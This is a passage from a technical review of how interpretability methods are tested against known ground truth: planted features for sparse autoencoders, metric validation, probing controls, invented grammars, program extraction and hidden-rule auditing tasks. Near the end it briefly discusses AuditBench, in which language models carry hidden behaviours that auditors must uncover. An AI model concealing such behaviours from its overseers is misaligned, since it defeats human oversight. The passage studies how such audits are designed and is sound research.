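Matching Pursuit SAEs showed the opposite pattern to Matryoshka SAEs, with the best explained variance but poor MCC and F1. The method looks attractive in the small example. With the true directions as its dictionary, it first picks entry 1, at strength 1.5, and subtracts it. That leaves (0, 0.87), which gives a reading of 0.75 for feature 2, which the ordinary encoder read as zero. But when the dictionary has to be learned in a crowded space, some entry nearly always points roughly towards whatever remains, so the method can keep reducing the error with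 entries that match no true feature.

To test this explanation, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the same features and reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256. As crowding increased, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations better, but their MCC and F1 fell. The other SAEs reconstructed less well. Researchers could not have observed this in a language model, where the true features are unknown and the crowding is fixed. The result also complicates O'Neill and colleagues' case for better encoders, since a more capable encoder can make up for wrong directions instead of helping to correct them.

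### Good reconstruction with almost no recovery

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They set each SAE's dictionary size and target number of active entries to the true values, so that these settings would not prevent it from finding the true dictionary. In one version all features were equally common, and in the other their frequencies ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 300,000.

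When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a dictionary entry with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

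When features had unequal frequencies, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. The SAEs mostly found the common features. Under these settings, the most common 9% of features produce about 59% of all activations, which helps explain how an SAE can miss about 90% of the features and still reconstruct fairly well. The most common 43% produce almost 99% of activations. If TopK found those features, it missed little of what happens in a typical sample, but it would not help a researcher looking for rare ones.

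Standard SAEs can fail in an easier setting too. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) planted 256 features in 64 dimensions, with an average of up to 8 active at a time, and trained 200 standard SAEs across ten combinations of settings. None recovered every feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. The typical feature's best match had a cosine similarity between 0.47 and 0.73, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. Doubling the training time made no difference in the setting where Plascencia tried it, and neither did a more common training procedure.

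Between about 75 and 123 entries were active at once in a 64-dimensional space. With more active entries than dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct almost anything without having the right directions, so the near-perfect reconstruction is less surprising. This fits TopK's success in the other experiment, since a strict limit of 20 active entries rules out such solutions.

Plascencia mainly wanted to find out when SAEs merge a feature with another that never occurs without it. In theory, the best solution for two such features under the standard training objective is to merge them. None of the 200 SAEs did, even when every feature belonged to such a pair. Doubling the number of entries improved the match with the true directions more than any change to the pairing or the sparsity penalty. Training evidently didn't reach the theoretical solution, so a proof about the best possible SAE may be of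 little use for predicting what trained SAEs do.

### Whether the packing is too dense

Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension because SAEs for language models often have 32 entries per dimension. But how crowded the features are depends much more on the number of dimensions than on this ratio. For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the average overlap with the nearest other feature is about 0.36. At the same ratio in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, it would be about 0.09. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that even a billion features in a model of that size would overlap by only about 0.15. By this measure, features in the sanity check are much more crowded than they are likely to be in a language model.

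Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives another benchmark. If K of N features are on and the directions are known, recovery requires roughly a constant times K·ln(N/K) dimensions. The table uses 1 for the constant.

| Generator | Features | On at once | Dimensions | K·ln(N/K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | 16 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Plascencia | 256 | 8 | 64 | 28 |
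| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 20 | 100 | 102 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 34 | 768 | 210 |

The sanity check sits right at the limit, while SynthSAEBench has more than three times the dimensions it needs.

Even so, density did not make the task impossible. When features were equally frequent, three SAE types failed, but TopK recovered practically every feature from the same kind of data. The test is fair for comparing SAEs, but it is a poor basis for predicting what share of a language model's features an SAE will find.

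Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types on SynthSAEBench, where crowding is less of a problem. They measured the average cosine similarity between true features and their nearest entries. TopK again did best, scoring 0.64 when it kept 20 entries and 0.83 when it kept 100. The other types scored between 0.31 and 0.50, and Matryoshka came last at both settings.

This contradicts the ranking by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who found Matryoshka best on the same benchmark. The two teams scored recovery differently, but their training recipes probably matter too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had tuned JumpReLU for synthetic data and given Matryoshka a new way to revive dead entries. A ranking of SAE types on planted features also depends on how well each type was trained, and separating the two effects would require a shared training recipe.

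### Random baselines

Language models have no planted features to compare an SAE's features with, so Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores can at least distinguish a trained SAE from a partly random one. They trained three restricted versions. The first has a frozen decoder, whose directions keep their random starting values. The second has a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. The third has a frozen encoder, so what each entry responds to is random, except for its threshold.

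They compared these with fully trained SAEs on several scores. For probing, they trained a classifier on the single entry that best predicts a concept, such as the language of a text. For causal editing, they changed entries so that the model would place Paris in Japan, for instance, while still saying that people there speak French. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on the middle of Gemma 2 2B:

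| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had one language model describe what activates an entry and another use the description to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were about as accurate for the soft-frozen version (0.88) as for the trained one (0.90). They conclude that good scores on these measures do not prove that an SAE has found real features. They present this as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on SAEs.

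The conclusion seems right, but "match" overstates how well the baselines did, since no single baseline equaled the trained SAEs on every measure. Across three layers in two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with almost any feature. That is high in 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The stricter version, with a limit of 0.95, can reach only about 0.31, so its scores of 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for causal editing are more convincing.

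Another weakness of causal editing is that an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, because the score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. On Llama 3 8B, the score barely separated the trained SAE (0.527) from one frozen SAE (0.485), even though the frozen SAE explained none of the variance and probing it did no better than chance.

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs found features even in transformers with random weights. A random network still passes on differences between its input words, so an entry that responds to one word may describe the activations correctly, but it isn't evidence that the network learned anything. A researcher who wants to claim that features were learned should run the same SAE on a randomly initialised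 copy of the network and report the difference.

### Checking the usual quality metrics

Researchers can also use planted features to test metrics. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE metrics for language models. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types on SynthSAEBench, measured their MCC and F1, and checked whether the SAEBench metrics ranked the SAEs in the same order. This required a synthetic version of each SAEBench metric.

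Sparse probing trains a classifier on the k most useful entries. In the synthetic version, the classifier predicts whether a certain feature is on, or whether a combination is, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098".

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests the separation of related concepts, such as four professions. The synthetic version uses four sibling features from one tree. It finds the n entries whose removal most damages one sibling's classifier, then subtracts the average damage to the other three classifiers from the damage to that one.

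Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on an unwanted feature because it always occurred with the intended feature in the training data. SCR then removes the n entries most closely associated with the unwanted feature and measures how much of the bias disappears.

The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and MCC. The correlation is 1 if the SAEs have the same order under both and −1 if the order is reversed. The settings are k = 1, 4 and 16 for sparse probing, and n = 10, 100 and 500 for the other two metrics.

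| Metric | Small setting | Medium setting | Large setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing does reasonably well. Its main weakness is that its scores saturate. With 16 entries, probes on nearly every SAE classified single features with more than 99% accuracy, although the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. As a control, Chanin also probed for rare features that the SAEs lacked the capacity to learn. Those scores were mostly unrelated to MCC, as they should be, but the correlation rose to about 0.7 in versions of the generator where features were on more often or varied more in strength.

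TPP has no relation to MCC at n = 10, the standard setting, and it tracked MCC better on the features that the SAEs had no room to represent. SCR looks acceptable at n = 10, but at larger n, better SAEs get worse scores. Even at n = 10, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true directions and activations, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Its correlation with MCC also varied between 0.90 and −0.10 when Chanin changed the generator's settings, although each figure comes from only five trained SAEs.

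Results from language models support the same conclusion. With n = 500, both TPP and SCR scores fell as training continued, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. When Chanin repeated the standard TPP test on one unchanged SAE with different random seeds, the standard deviation was 39% of the average score. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR, and the evidence supports this.

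"True quality" is less clear-cut than the table suggests because MCC and F1 can disagree. MCC measures how well the dictionary matches the true features, while F1 measures whether its entries activate when they should. As SAEs use more active entries, F1 mostly falls while MCC holds steady or rises. Sparse probing of single features has a correlation with F1 that drops to −0.22 at k = 16, and TPP's is −0.69 at its standard setting. Chanin's standard is lenient, since it counts a metric as valid if it tracks either score.

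The description test and causal editing need real language, so planted features cannot check them. Chanin tested them more crudely by shuffling the decoder of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so that every entry kept its activations but got another entry's direction. The causal editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and TPP and SCR dropped to about zero. Sparse probing and the description test use only the encoder, so their scores did not change, and an SAE can pass both even if all its decoder directions are wrong. This helps explain why Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs with random decoders did so well at probing.

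## Training models on invented languages with a known grammar

Planted features are fully known, but no network uses them. Researchers who invent a language can test a method on a trained network and still know part of the answer. They write a grammar, generate text from it and train a network on the text in the ordinary way. The grammar gives every token hidden properties, called latent variables, such as its part of speech or how deeply it is nested. The tester therefore knows what a good model of the language has to keep track of, but not how this particular network does it, because the network learns its own weights.

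### Brackets, sums and simple English

A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) has five parts:

- terminal symbols, which appear in finished strings
- non-terminal symbols, which stand for phrases yet to be filled in
- a start symbol, which is one of the non-terminals
- rules that replace a non-terminal with other symbols
- a probability for each rule, with the rules for any one non-terminal adding up to 1

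To generate a string, a program begins with the start symbol and replaces non-terminals by randomly chosen rules until none are left.

Dyck languages consist of correctly matched brackets. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, use one with two types of bracket, called Dyck-2. Its rules are as follows, with "or" between alternatives:

S → S S or B₁ or B₂

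B₁ → ( S ) or

B₂ → [ S ] or [ ]

The string ( [ ] ) takes seven steps:

S ⇒ S S ⇒ B₁ S ⇒ ( S ) S ⇒ ( B₂ ) S ⇒ ( [ ] ) S ⇒ ( [ ] ) B₁ ⇒ ( [ ] )

Suppose S → S S has probability 0.2, the other two rules for S have 0.4 each, and the remaining rules have 0.5 each. Multiplying the probabilities of the seven rules gives this string a probability of 0.0016. The grammar also gives the labels for each token:

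| Token | Brackets still open | Depth | What may come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | ( | 1 | ( or [ or ) |
| [ | ( [ | 2 | ( or [ or ] |
| ] | ( | 1 | ( or [ or ) |
| ) | none | 0 | ( or [ or the end |
| ( | ( | 1 | ( or [ or ) |
| ) | none | 0 | ( or [ or the end |

The list of open brackets is a stack, because the last one opened has to be the first one closed.

Menon and colleagues use two more languages. Expr consists of arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its one, two or three operands. Its latent variable counts the expressions still missing. The count starts at 1, and a token that takes n operands adds n − 1 to it. After each token of "plus, negate, 7, 4", the count is 2, 2, 1 and then 0, which means the expression is complete. The third language is a fragment of English with six parts of speech and ten words for each.

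### Checking analysis methods on arithmetic

*Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language* (Chrupała and Alishahi, 2019) trains three recurrent networks of the same design on bracketed sums and differences, calculated modulo 10. In ((6+2)−(3+7)), for example, the left half is 8, the right half is 0 and the whole expression is 8. One network outputs the expression's value, one outputs the depth of its tree, and one rewrites it with the operators in front. The depth network can ignore which digits it reads, and the rewriting network needs the digits and the structure but not the value. The results of a sound analysis method should reflect these differences.

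They compared three methods. The first is a probe that predicts the value or the depth from the network's activations. The second, representational similarity analysis (RSA), takes pairs of expressions and checks whether those with similar activations also have similar values, depths or trees. Two trees count as similar if they share many fragments. The third, which they introduced, describes each expression by its similarity to 200 reference expressions and uses regression to predict the similarities between trees, for example, from the similarities between activations. All the scores are correlations:

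| Network | Value, probe | Depth, probe | Depth, RSA | Tree, RSA | Tree, RSA with regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.23 | −0.33 | 0.63 |
| Trained on value | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Trained on depth | −0.03 | 1.00 | 0.72 | −0.06 | 0.87 |
| Trained to rewrite | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.96 |

The methods mostly pass the test, since they find the value only in the network whose task requires it, and the rewriting network scores highest for trees. But a probe can also read depth from an untrained network, with a correlation of 0.80, which is higher than for the network trained on values. Deeper expressions tend to be longer, and even random weights probably produce different activations for long and short inputs. A depth score of 0.70 therefore isn't evidence that a network has learned anything about depth.

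Chrupała and Alishahi recommend subtracting the untrained network's score for plain RSA, which puts the effect of training on the rewriting network's tree score at 0.53 + 0.33 = 0.86. They advise against subtraction for the two methods that use regression, because a trained network may carry the same information as an untrained one in a completely different form, and the two scores would cancel.

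### Control tasks and selectivity

An untrained network shows how much a probe can read without any learning by the network. A control task measures how much the probe learns by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the idea for probes that predict linguistic properties. For part of speech, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag and then relabels the whole dataset with these tags. If "walk" draws "preposition", it is a preposition in every sentence. The language model can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. The score is

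selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

For example, one probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 94.28% on real parts of speech and 74.48% on random ones, so its selectivity is 19.80 percentage points. Barez and colleagues explain that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe found the property or exploited something else. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones at similar accuracy on parts of speech, which is an argument for simple probes.

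Other papers dispute what the control task measures. In *Probing via Prompting*, the control task made the paper's probe look the least selective of those compared, although other evidence suggested it was the most selective. The paper's explanation is that activations can still contain what the control task needs, even though the labels are random. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the best strategy for that task is to memorise the vocabulary and guess the most common tag for new words. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring probes by how compactly they encode the labels, which it says avoids the tuning that selectivity requires.

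The invented English is an extreme case of the first objection. It has only 60 words, each with one part of speech, and the network's activations have 128 dimensions. If the words' activations point in sufficiently different directions, a linear probe can fit any assignment of tags to words. The probe would then score 100% on both tasks and have a selectivity of zero, even if the network groups its adjectives together.

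A probe for bracket depth is more likely to use position as a shortcut than token type, because depth has to be low near both ends of a string and the same bracket occurs at many depths. Random tags for each token type would therefore be the wrong control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a similar position shortcut. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer, and states from early positions succeed more often. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe that uses only position does equally well on the real and shuffled labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

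In real language, meaning is another shortcut. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained probes to recover the grammatical links between words in normal English sentences. They then tested the probes on the same sentences with many words replaced by invented ones, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". For one type of probe, the share of correct links found fell by 15.4 percentage points, averaged over three language models. With the other type, BERT's lead over a simple baseline fell by 53%. The fault may lie with the probes rather than the language models, because the probes had never seen such sentences in training. The paper suggests training syntactic probes on artificial collections of parsed sentences. The words in a language generated by a PCFG have no meaning at all, which removes this shortcut.

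### Grammar variables in sparse autoencoders

Menon and colleagues trained a small transformer with two layers on each of their three languages. More than 99% of the strings that these networks generate are valid. They then trained SAEs on the output of the first layer, inspected the dictionary entries by hand, guessed what each one responds to, and calculated the correlation between the guess and the entry's activation:

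| Language | What the entry responds to | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Expr | Exactly one more expression needed | 0.972 |
| English | Adverbs | 0.999 |
| English | Adjectives | 0.985 |
| English | Verbs | 0.964 |
| English | Conjunctions | 0.932 |
| Dyck-2 | Depth of 11 or more | 0.924 |
| Dyck-2 | No open bracket of the second type | 0.814 |

These entries clearly relate to the grammar's variables, but some take a different form. The table has no entry for depth, only one for depth above a threshold. Other entries link the two brackets of a pair, so that the activation at the opening bracket determines the one at the closing bracket. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that each language has several equivalent descriptions. An SAE without a "depth" entry may therefore still describe the network correctly.

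The results depended heavily on how they trained the SAEs. As a test, they replaced the network's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured the percentage of generated strings that were still valid. They tried two ways of enforcing sparsity and four ways of normalising the data:

| Language and sparsity method | No normalisation | Inputs and decoder, plus a learned offset | Inputs only | Inputs and reconstructions |
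|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2, penalty | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Dyck-2, TopK | 49.3 | 3.5 | 50.0 | 0.1 |
| Expr, penalty | 33.3 | 6.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Expr, TopK | 99.9 | 69.1 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| English, penalty | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| English, TopK | 92.5 | 50.1 | 80.8 | 0.4 |

Each figure is an average over several dictionary sizes and sparsity settings, so a low average may include a few good SAEs. Even so, a seemingly minor technical choice can make a nearly perfect SAE useless.

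Menon and colleagues then tested whether the entries affect the network's output. They held an entry fixed at values between minus and plus its largest observed activation while the network generated text. If the "one more expression" entry controlled the count, a high value should make the network stop after one expression. In all four examples they list, the network instead produced exactly the required number, from one to eight. Changing the adjective entry had essentially no effect on the mix of parts of speech or the share of grammatical sentences.

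The network may still use these variables, since other entries may carry the same information and changing one would then not be enough. That is especially plausible for the English and Dyck-2 entries in the table, which come from SAEs that allow 128 active entries in a space of 128 dimensions. Like Plascencia's SAEs, these could reconstruct well from wrong directions. The result for the "one more expression" entry is harder to explain this way, because its SAE allows only 16 active entries.

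As a remedy, they added a term to the SAE's training loss. Let g(l) be the network's output when the SAE's entries have the values l. For two similar tokens with entries l₁ and l₂, and a random λ between 0 and 1, the term is the mean squared difference between

g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) and λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂).

This term rewards entries whose changes lead to proportionate changes in the output. With it, raising the adjective entries made nouns more likely, as it should, because only a noun can follow an adjective in this grammar. Large changes also made most sentences ungrammatical.

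The new SAEs had entries for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, but not for the other parts of speech, and Menon and colleagues found no interpretable entries at all for Dyck-2 and Expr. A likely reason is that what can follow an adjective, verb or adverb is always the same, while what can follow a noun depends on whether it is a subject or an object. The network needs attention to work that out, and attention is far from linear, so the new term discourages entries that act through it. To check this, they changed an adjective entry and passed on only the resulting change in either the second layer's MLP output or its attention output. The MLP change reproduced nearly the whole effect, and the attention change almost none of it. In a natural language model, it would have been much harder to notice which features the new loss had excluded.

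### Comparing autoencoders by part of speech

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) used the same English grammar to test a theory about why different types of SAE find different features. An entry in a standard or JumpReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. A TopK SAE activates a fixed number of entries for each input, which suits concepts that all take up the same number of dimensions. The paper introduced an alternative, SpaDE, in which each entry has a location in activation space and responds to inputs close to it. The entries compete, and the number of active ones can vary.

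Each entry's F1 score measures how well its activity picks out one part of speech. The best SpaDE entries reached a perfect F1 of 1. Standard and JumpReLU SAEs scored lower, and their best sparsity differed between parts of speech. TopK likewise needed different values of k to reconstruct different parts of speech well.

Hindupur and colleagues reported the best results from a range of settings for the other three types but took SpaDE's setting from an earlier experiment on artificial clusters, which put SpaDE at a disadvantage. The task, however, suited SpaDE. Each word in this grammar has exactly one part of speech, and the parts of speech form clusters in the activations, which is the arrangement SpaDE is designed for. Hindupur and colleagues note that they studied only concepts that exclude each other. Even a perfect F1 wouldn't show that an entry affects the output, and Menon and colleagues'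 adjective entry did not affect it.

### Attention patterns that look arbitrary

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) found that two-layer transformers trained on brackets typically don't have the attention patterns expected if they worked like a program with a stack, with a head that looks back at the most recent open bracket.

They also proved that the attention patterns don't have to be stack-like. For two-layer transformers with a simple first layer, they derived a balance condition on attention that is necessary and sufficient for optimal predictions on strings of any length. Roughly, a matched pair of brackets doesn't affect what comes next, so its two contributions have to cancel. If an opening bracket contributes +1 times its attention weight and the matching closing bracket contributes −1 times its weight, they cancel whenever the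 two weights are equal. The weights can be large or small and can differ from pair to pair, so a stack-like pattern is only one of many that work. For strings of limited length, approximate balance is enough. Training networks to be more balanced also helped them handle longer strings.

Menon and colleagues summarise the result as showing that attention can be nearly random without affecting performance. The result is a warning about methods that examine one component at a time, which Wen and colleagues call myopic. A researcher who sees no stack in an attention map can't conclude that the network fails to track nesting, and a test builder can't mark a tool wrong for failing to report a stack.

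### Extracting programs from trained transformers

Recovering an algorithm therefore requires looking at how the components work together. Huang and colleagues do this by turning a whole trained transformer into a program in D-RASP, a version of RASP with the softmax attention of real transformers. Their method has three steps:

1. Translate the network into an equivalent program with a separate variable for each path that information can take through it. This requires replacing layer normalisation, whose scaling depends on the input, with a fixed linear operation.
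2. Remove as many lines as possible. Training adjusts a gate on each part of the program, trading agreement with the original network against length.
3. Replace the remaining learned matrices and functions with simple named operations, such as "key equals query", wherever the output allows it.

They count the result as a success if the program makes the same predictions as the network, at every scored position, on at least 90% of inputs. The second step removes most of the code. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string, a one-layer network first became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network became one of 16,201,616 lines. The second step reduced both to the same three-line program, which counts how often each symbol occurs and outputs the most common one.

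A four-line program came from a network trained on brackets of one type, nested at most four deep. The network's task was to name every symbol that could come next. Attention weights all positions equally, which gives the fractions of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker at the start of the string. The marker occurs exactly once, so the program can recover the depth from the fractions:

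depth = (fraction opening − fraction closing) / (fraction start marker).

After the marker, two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the program calculates the depth as (2/4 − 1/4)/(1/4) = 1. It allows another opening bracket if the depth is below 4, a closing bracket if it is above 0, and the end of the string if it is 0. The programs for maximum depths of 2 and 12 give opening and closing brackets different attention weights and correct for the difference later. Because there is only one type of bracket, the programs need only a count, not a stack.

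Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They expected to find simple programs only in networks that still worked on the longer inputs. This held for all the networks in their main comparison on eleven algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying. Networks for eight of the tasks worked on longer inputs and yielded programs, while those for parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols failed on longer inputs and yielded no programs. Networks for 14 of 17 formal languages worked on longer inputs, but only nine of these 14 yielded programs.

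In the other five cases, the network depended on its layer normalisation, so the translation failed at the first step. One of these is the bracket language with a maximum depth of 3, although the translation worked for depths 2, 4 and 12. Another is just "abab" repeated. When the method fails on a network that can't handle longer inputs, Huang and colleagues treat the failure as a finding about the network. But these five networks made no errors on inputs of up to 150 tokens, and their languages are simple, so the failures may well reflect a limit of the method.

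They also trained ten networks with different random seeds for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks. The table shows five of them:

| Task | Coped with longer inputs | Yielded a program | Different circuits | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| More zeros or ones | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Copying, no repeated symbols | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
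| Three interleaved "more zeros or ones" | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The link between handling longer inputs and yielding a simple program is weaker here. Three networks that handled longer inputs yielded no program, and two that failed on longer inputs yielded one. The first two rows are more encouraging. Networks with different circuits ran the same program, because a program doesn't specify which head or layer carries out each line.

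These programs can't be checked against an original, because nobody wrote one before training. Other researchers have tried to recover RASP programs from Tracr's compiled transformers, where the original is available for comparison. For trained networks, the evidence for the programs is the 90% agreement, the similarity between seeds and the fit with algorithms that theorists had already proposed.

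Huang and colleagues also looked at six networks that were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens and failed on longer ones. When they required a program to match a network only on the shorter inputs, three of the networks passed the layer normalisation step that had stopped them before. The other three still failed completely, although they gave the right answer on at least 99.4% of the shorter inputs.

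## Hiding a random rule in a function or a language model

Huang and colleagues had no original program to compare their extracted programs with. A test builder can provide a known answer by choosing a rule at random, hiding it in a function or a language model, and asking an automated agent to recover it. The agent is a language model that sends queries or receives a tool's output, then reports a rule in words or code.

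A freshly drawn rule also prevents the agent from relying on memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared an automated system's circuit explanations with human experts' explanations on six published tasks. The system looked competitive, but language models can reproduce published findings from memory or by informed guessing. The experts' explanations can also be subjective or incomplete.

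### Functions that an agent can query

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built 2,275 functions that imitate parts of neural networks:

| Kind | Number | Simple example | Harder example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 1,000 | ax + b | \|x\|, but random values between two unknown bounds |
| String | 1,000 | Reverse "apple" | Reverse "apple", then replace "a" with "b" |
| Word-based | 275 | Country to capital | Country to capital, but undefined for Asia |

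About 15% of the numeric functions have random noise added to their output, and another 15% have a corrupted region like the one in the table. Others are sums or products of two functions, or small networks trained to approximate a function.

Some of the word-based functions imitate a neuron that responds to a concept, such as road transport, or to either of two unrelated concepts. Each function prompts a language model, Vicuna, to answer 1 if the input word is related to the concept and 0 if not. It then returns p₁/(p₀ + p₁), where p₁ and p₀ are Vicuna's probabilities of answering 1 and 0. This works well enough for a test, since the average output was 0.85 for words that people had associated with the concept and 0.08 for words from other concepts.

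The agent sees none of this. It chooses inputs, runs the function on them and reads the outputs, for as many rounds as it likes, then describes the function. For numeric and string functions it also writes code. If f is the true function and g is the agent's code, a numeric answer passes when

mean of (f(x) − g(x))² / mean of f(x)² < 0.1

for x between −128 and 128. Code for a string function has to give exactly the right output on ten test inputs. To score a description in words, a second language model reads it and picks which of three input-output pairs it fits. One pair comes from the function and two from others of the same kind, so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

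The numeric threshold is lenient. In one published run, the true function drops from 9.7 to 0.7 around x = 5.7. GPT-4 queried every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at x = 5, yet it wrote code in which the drop ends by x = 0. The error comes to about 0.04, so this code would pass. Missing a corrupted region also adds little error. For |x|, missing a region 20 units long can't raise the error above about 0.06.

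GPT-4 was the best agent in 2023, and it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its code passed for 33% of numeric functions and 23% of string functions, although its descriptions of string functions scored 82%. On concepts, it scored 56% when it chose all its own inputs and 89% when it received ten example words, two of them related to the concept. Agents tended to start with words like "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a function that responds to arachnids. They also tended to miss small corrupted regions.

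These scores are out of date, but later work still uses the design. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, from the same group at MIT CSAIL, moves on to real networks and describes an agent that designs experiments on their components. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) uses 96 hidden systems, including logic circuits and ciphers, to test the reasoning of the language model that sends the queries.

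A harder version uses models trained on data from real patients. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict the outcome of a stroke and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. A flaw might reverse the effect of a known risk factor or lower the predicted risk for one group of patients. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could make up patients and see what a model predicted for them, but nobody told it that some models had planted flaws. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs.

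It also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 reports that could be checked failed the check. Most of the failed reports described a real step in the model that was too small to pass, but 15% of the checkable reports had no counterpart in the model. A script that Liu and Yang wrote with the three kinds of flaw in mind found all 24.

In some runs on two neural networks, GPT-6 Astra had the weights as well as queries. With the weights, its written approximations explained 95.1% of the variation in the networks' outputs, compared with 94.7% from queries alone. Two networks are a small sample, but a white-box tool can evidently add little when a strong agent can query freely.

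### When the model can state its own rule

When the rule is hidden in a language model, an agent can also try asking the model for it. This can work even if the model was trained only on bare answers. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) found that models finetuned only on a function's inputs and outputs can then describe the function. So if an agent equipped with an SAE recovers a hidden rule from such a model, the SAE may have made the difference, or the agent may have learned everything it needed by asking. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder.

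Zhong and colleagues see this problem in *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing tools on language models with hidden behaviours. They say it doesn't control the models' explanations or the number of black-box queries, so an auditor can often elicit the hidden behaviour directly. They add that its black-box auditor had a large budget, while its SAE results came from a fixed set of 50 prompts.

They express the problem as a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the queries with the model's answers, V the explanation elicited from the model and W the tool's output. X is a new input and Y is the model's answer to it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the given information, then

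0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The conditional mutual information I measures how much someone who already has D, V and X can learn about the answer from W. If the explanation states the full rule correctly, the answer to every new input follows from it, so I is zero and even a perfect tool cannot improve the predictions.

The left side holds because a predictor can always ignore W. For the right side, the best predictor chooses the more likely answer, so its accuracy is ½ plus the average distance between the probability of yes and ½. The tool can raise accuracy only by shifting that probability, and Pinsker's inequality bounds the average shift in terms of the information in W.

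The limit is loose away from zero. A gain of 5 percentage points requires only 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats of information, while a fair coin toss carries 0.69. The limit also applies only to the best possible predictors. An ordinary agent may overlook something in D, and a tool that points it out can raise the agent's accuracy without adding any information.

### Pando's three conditions

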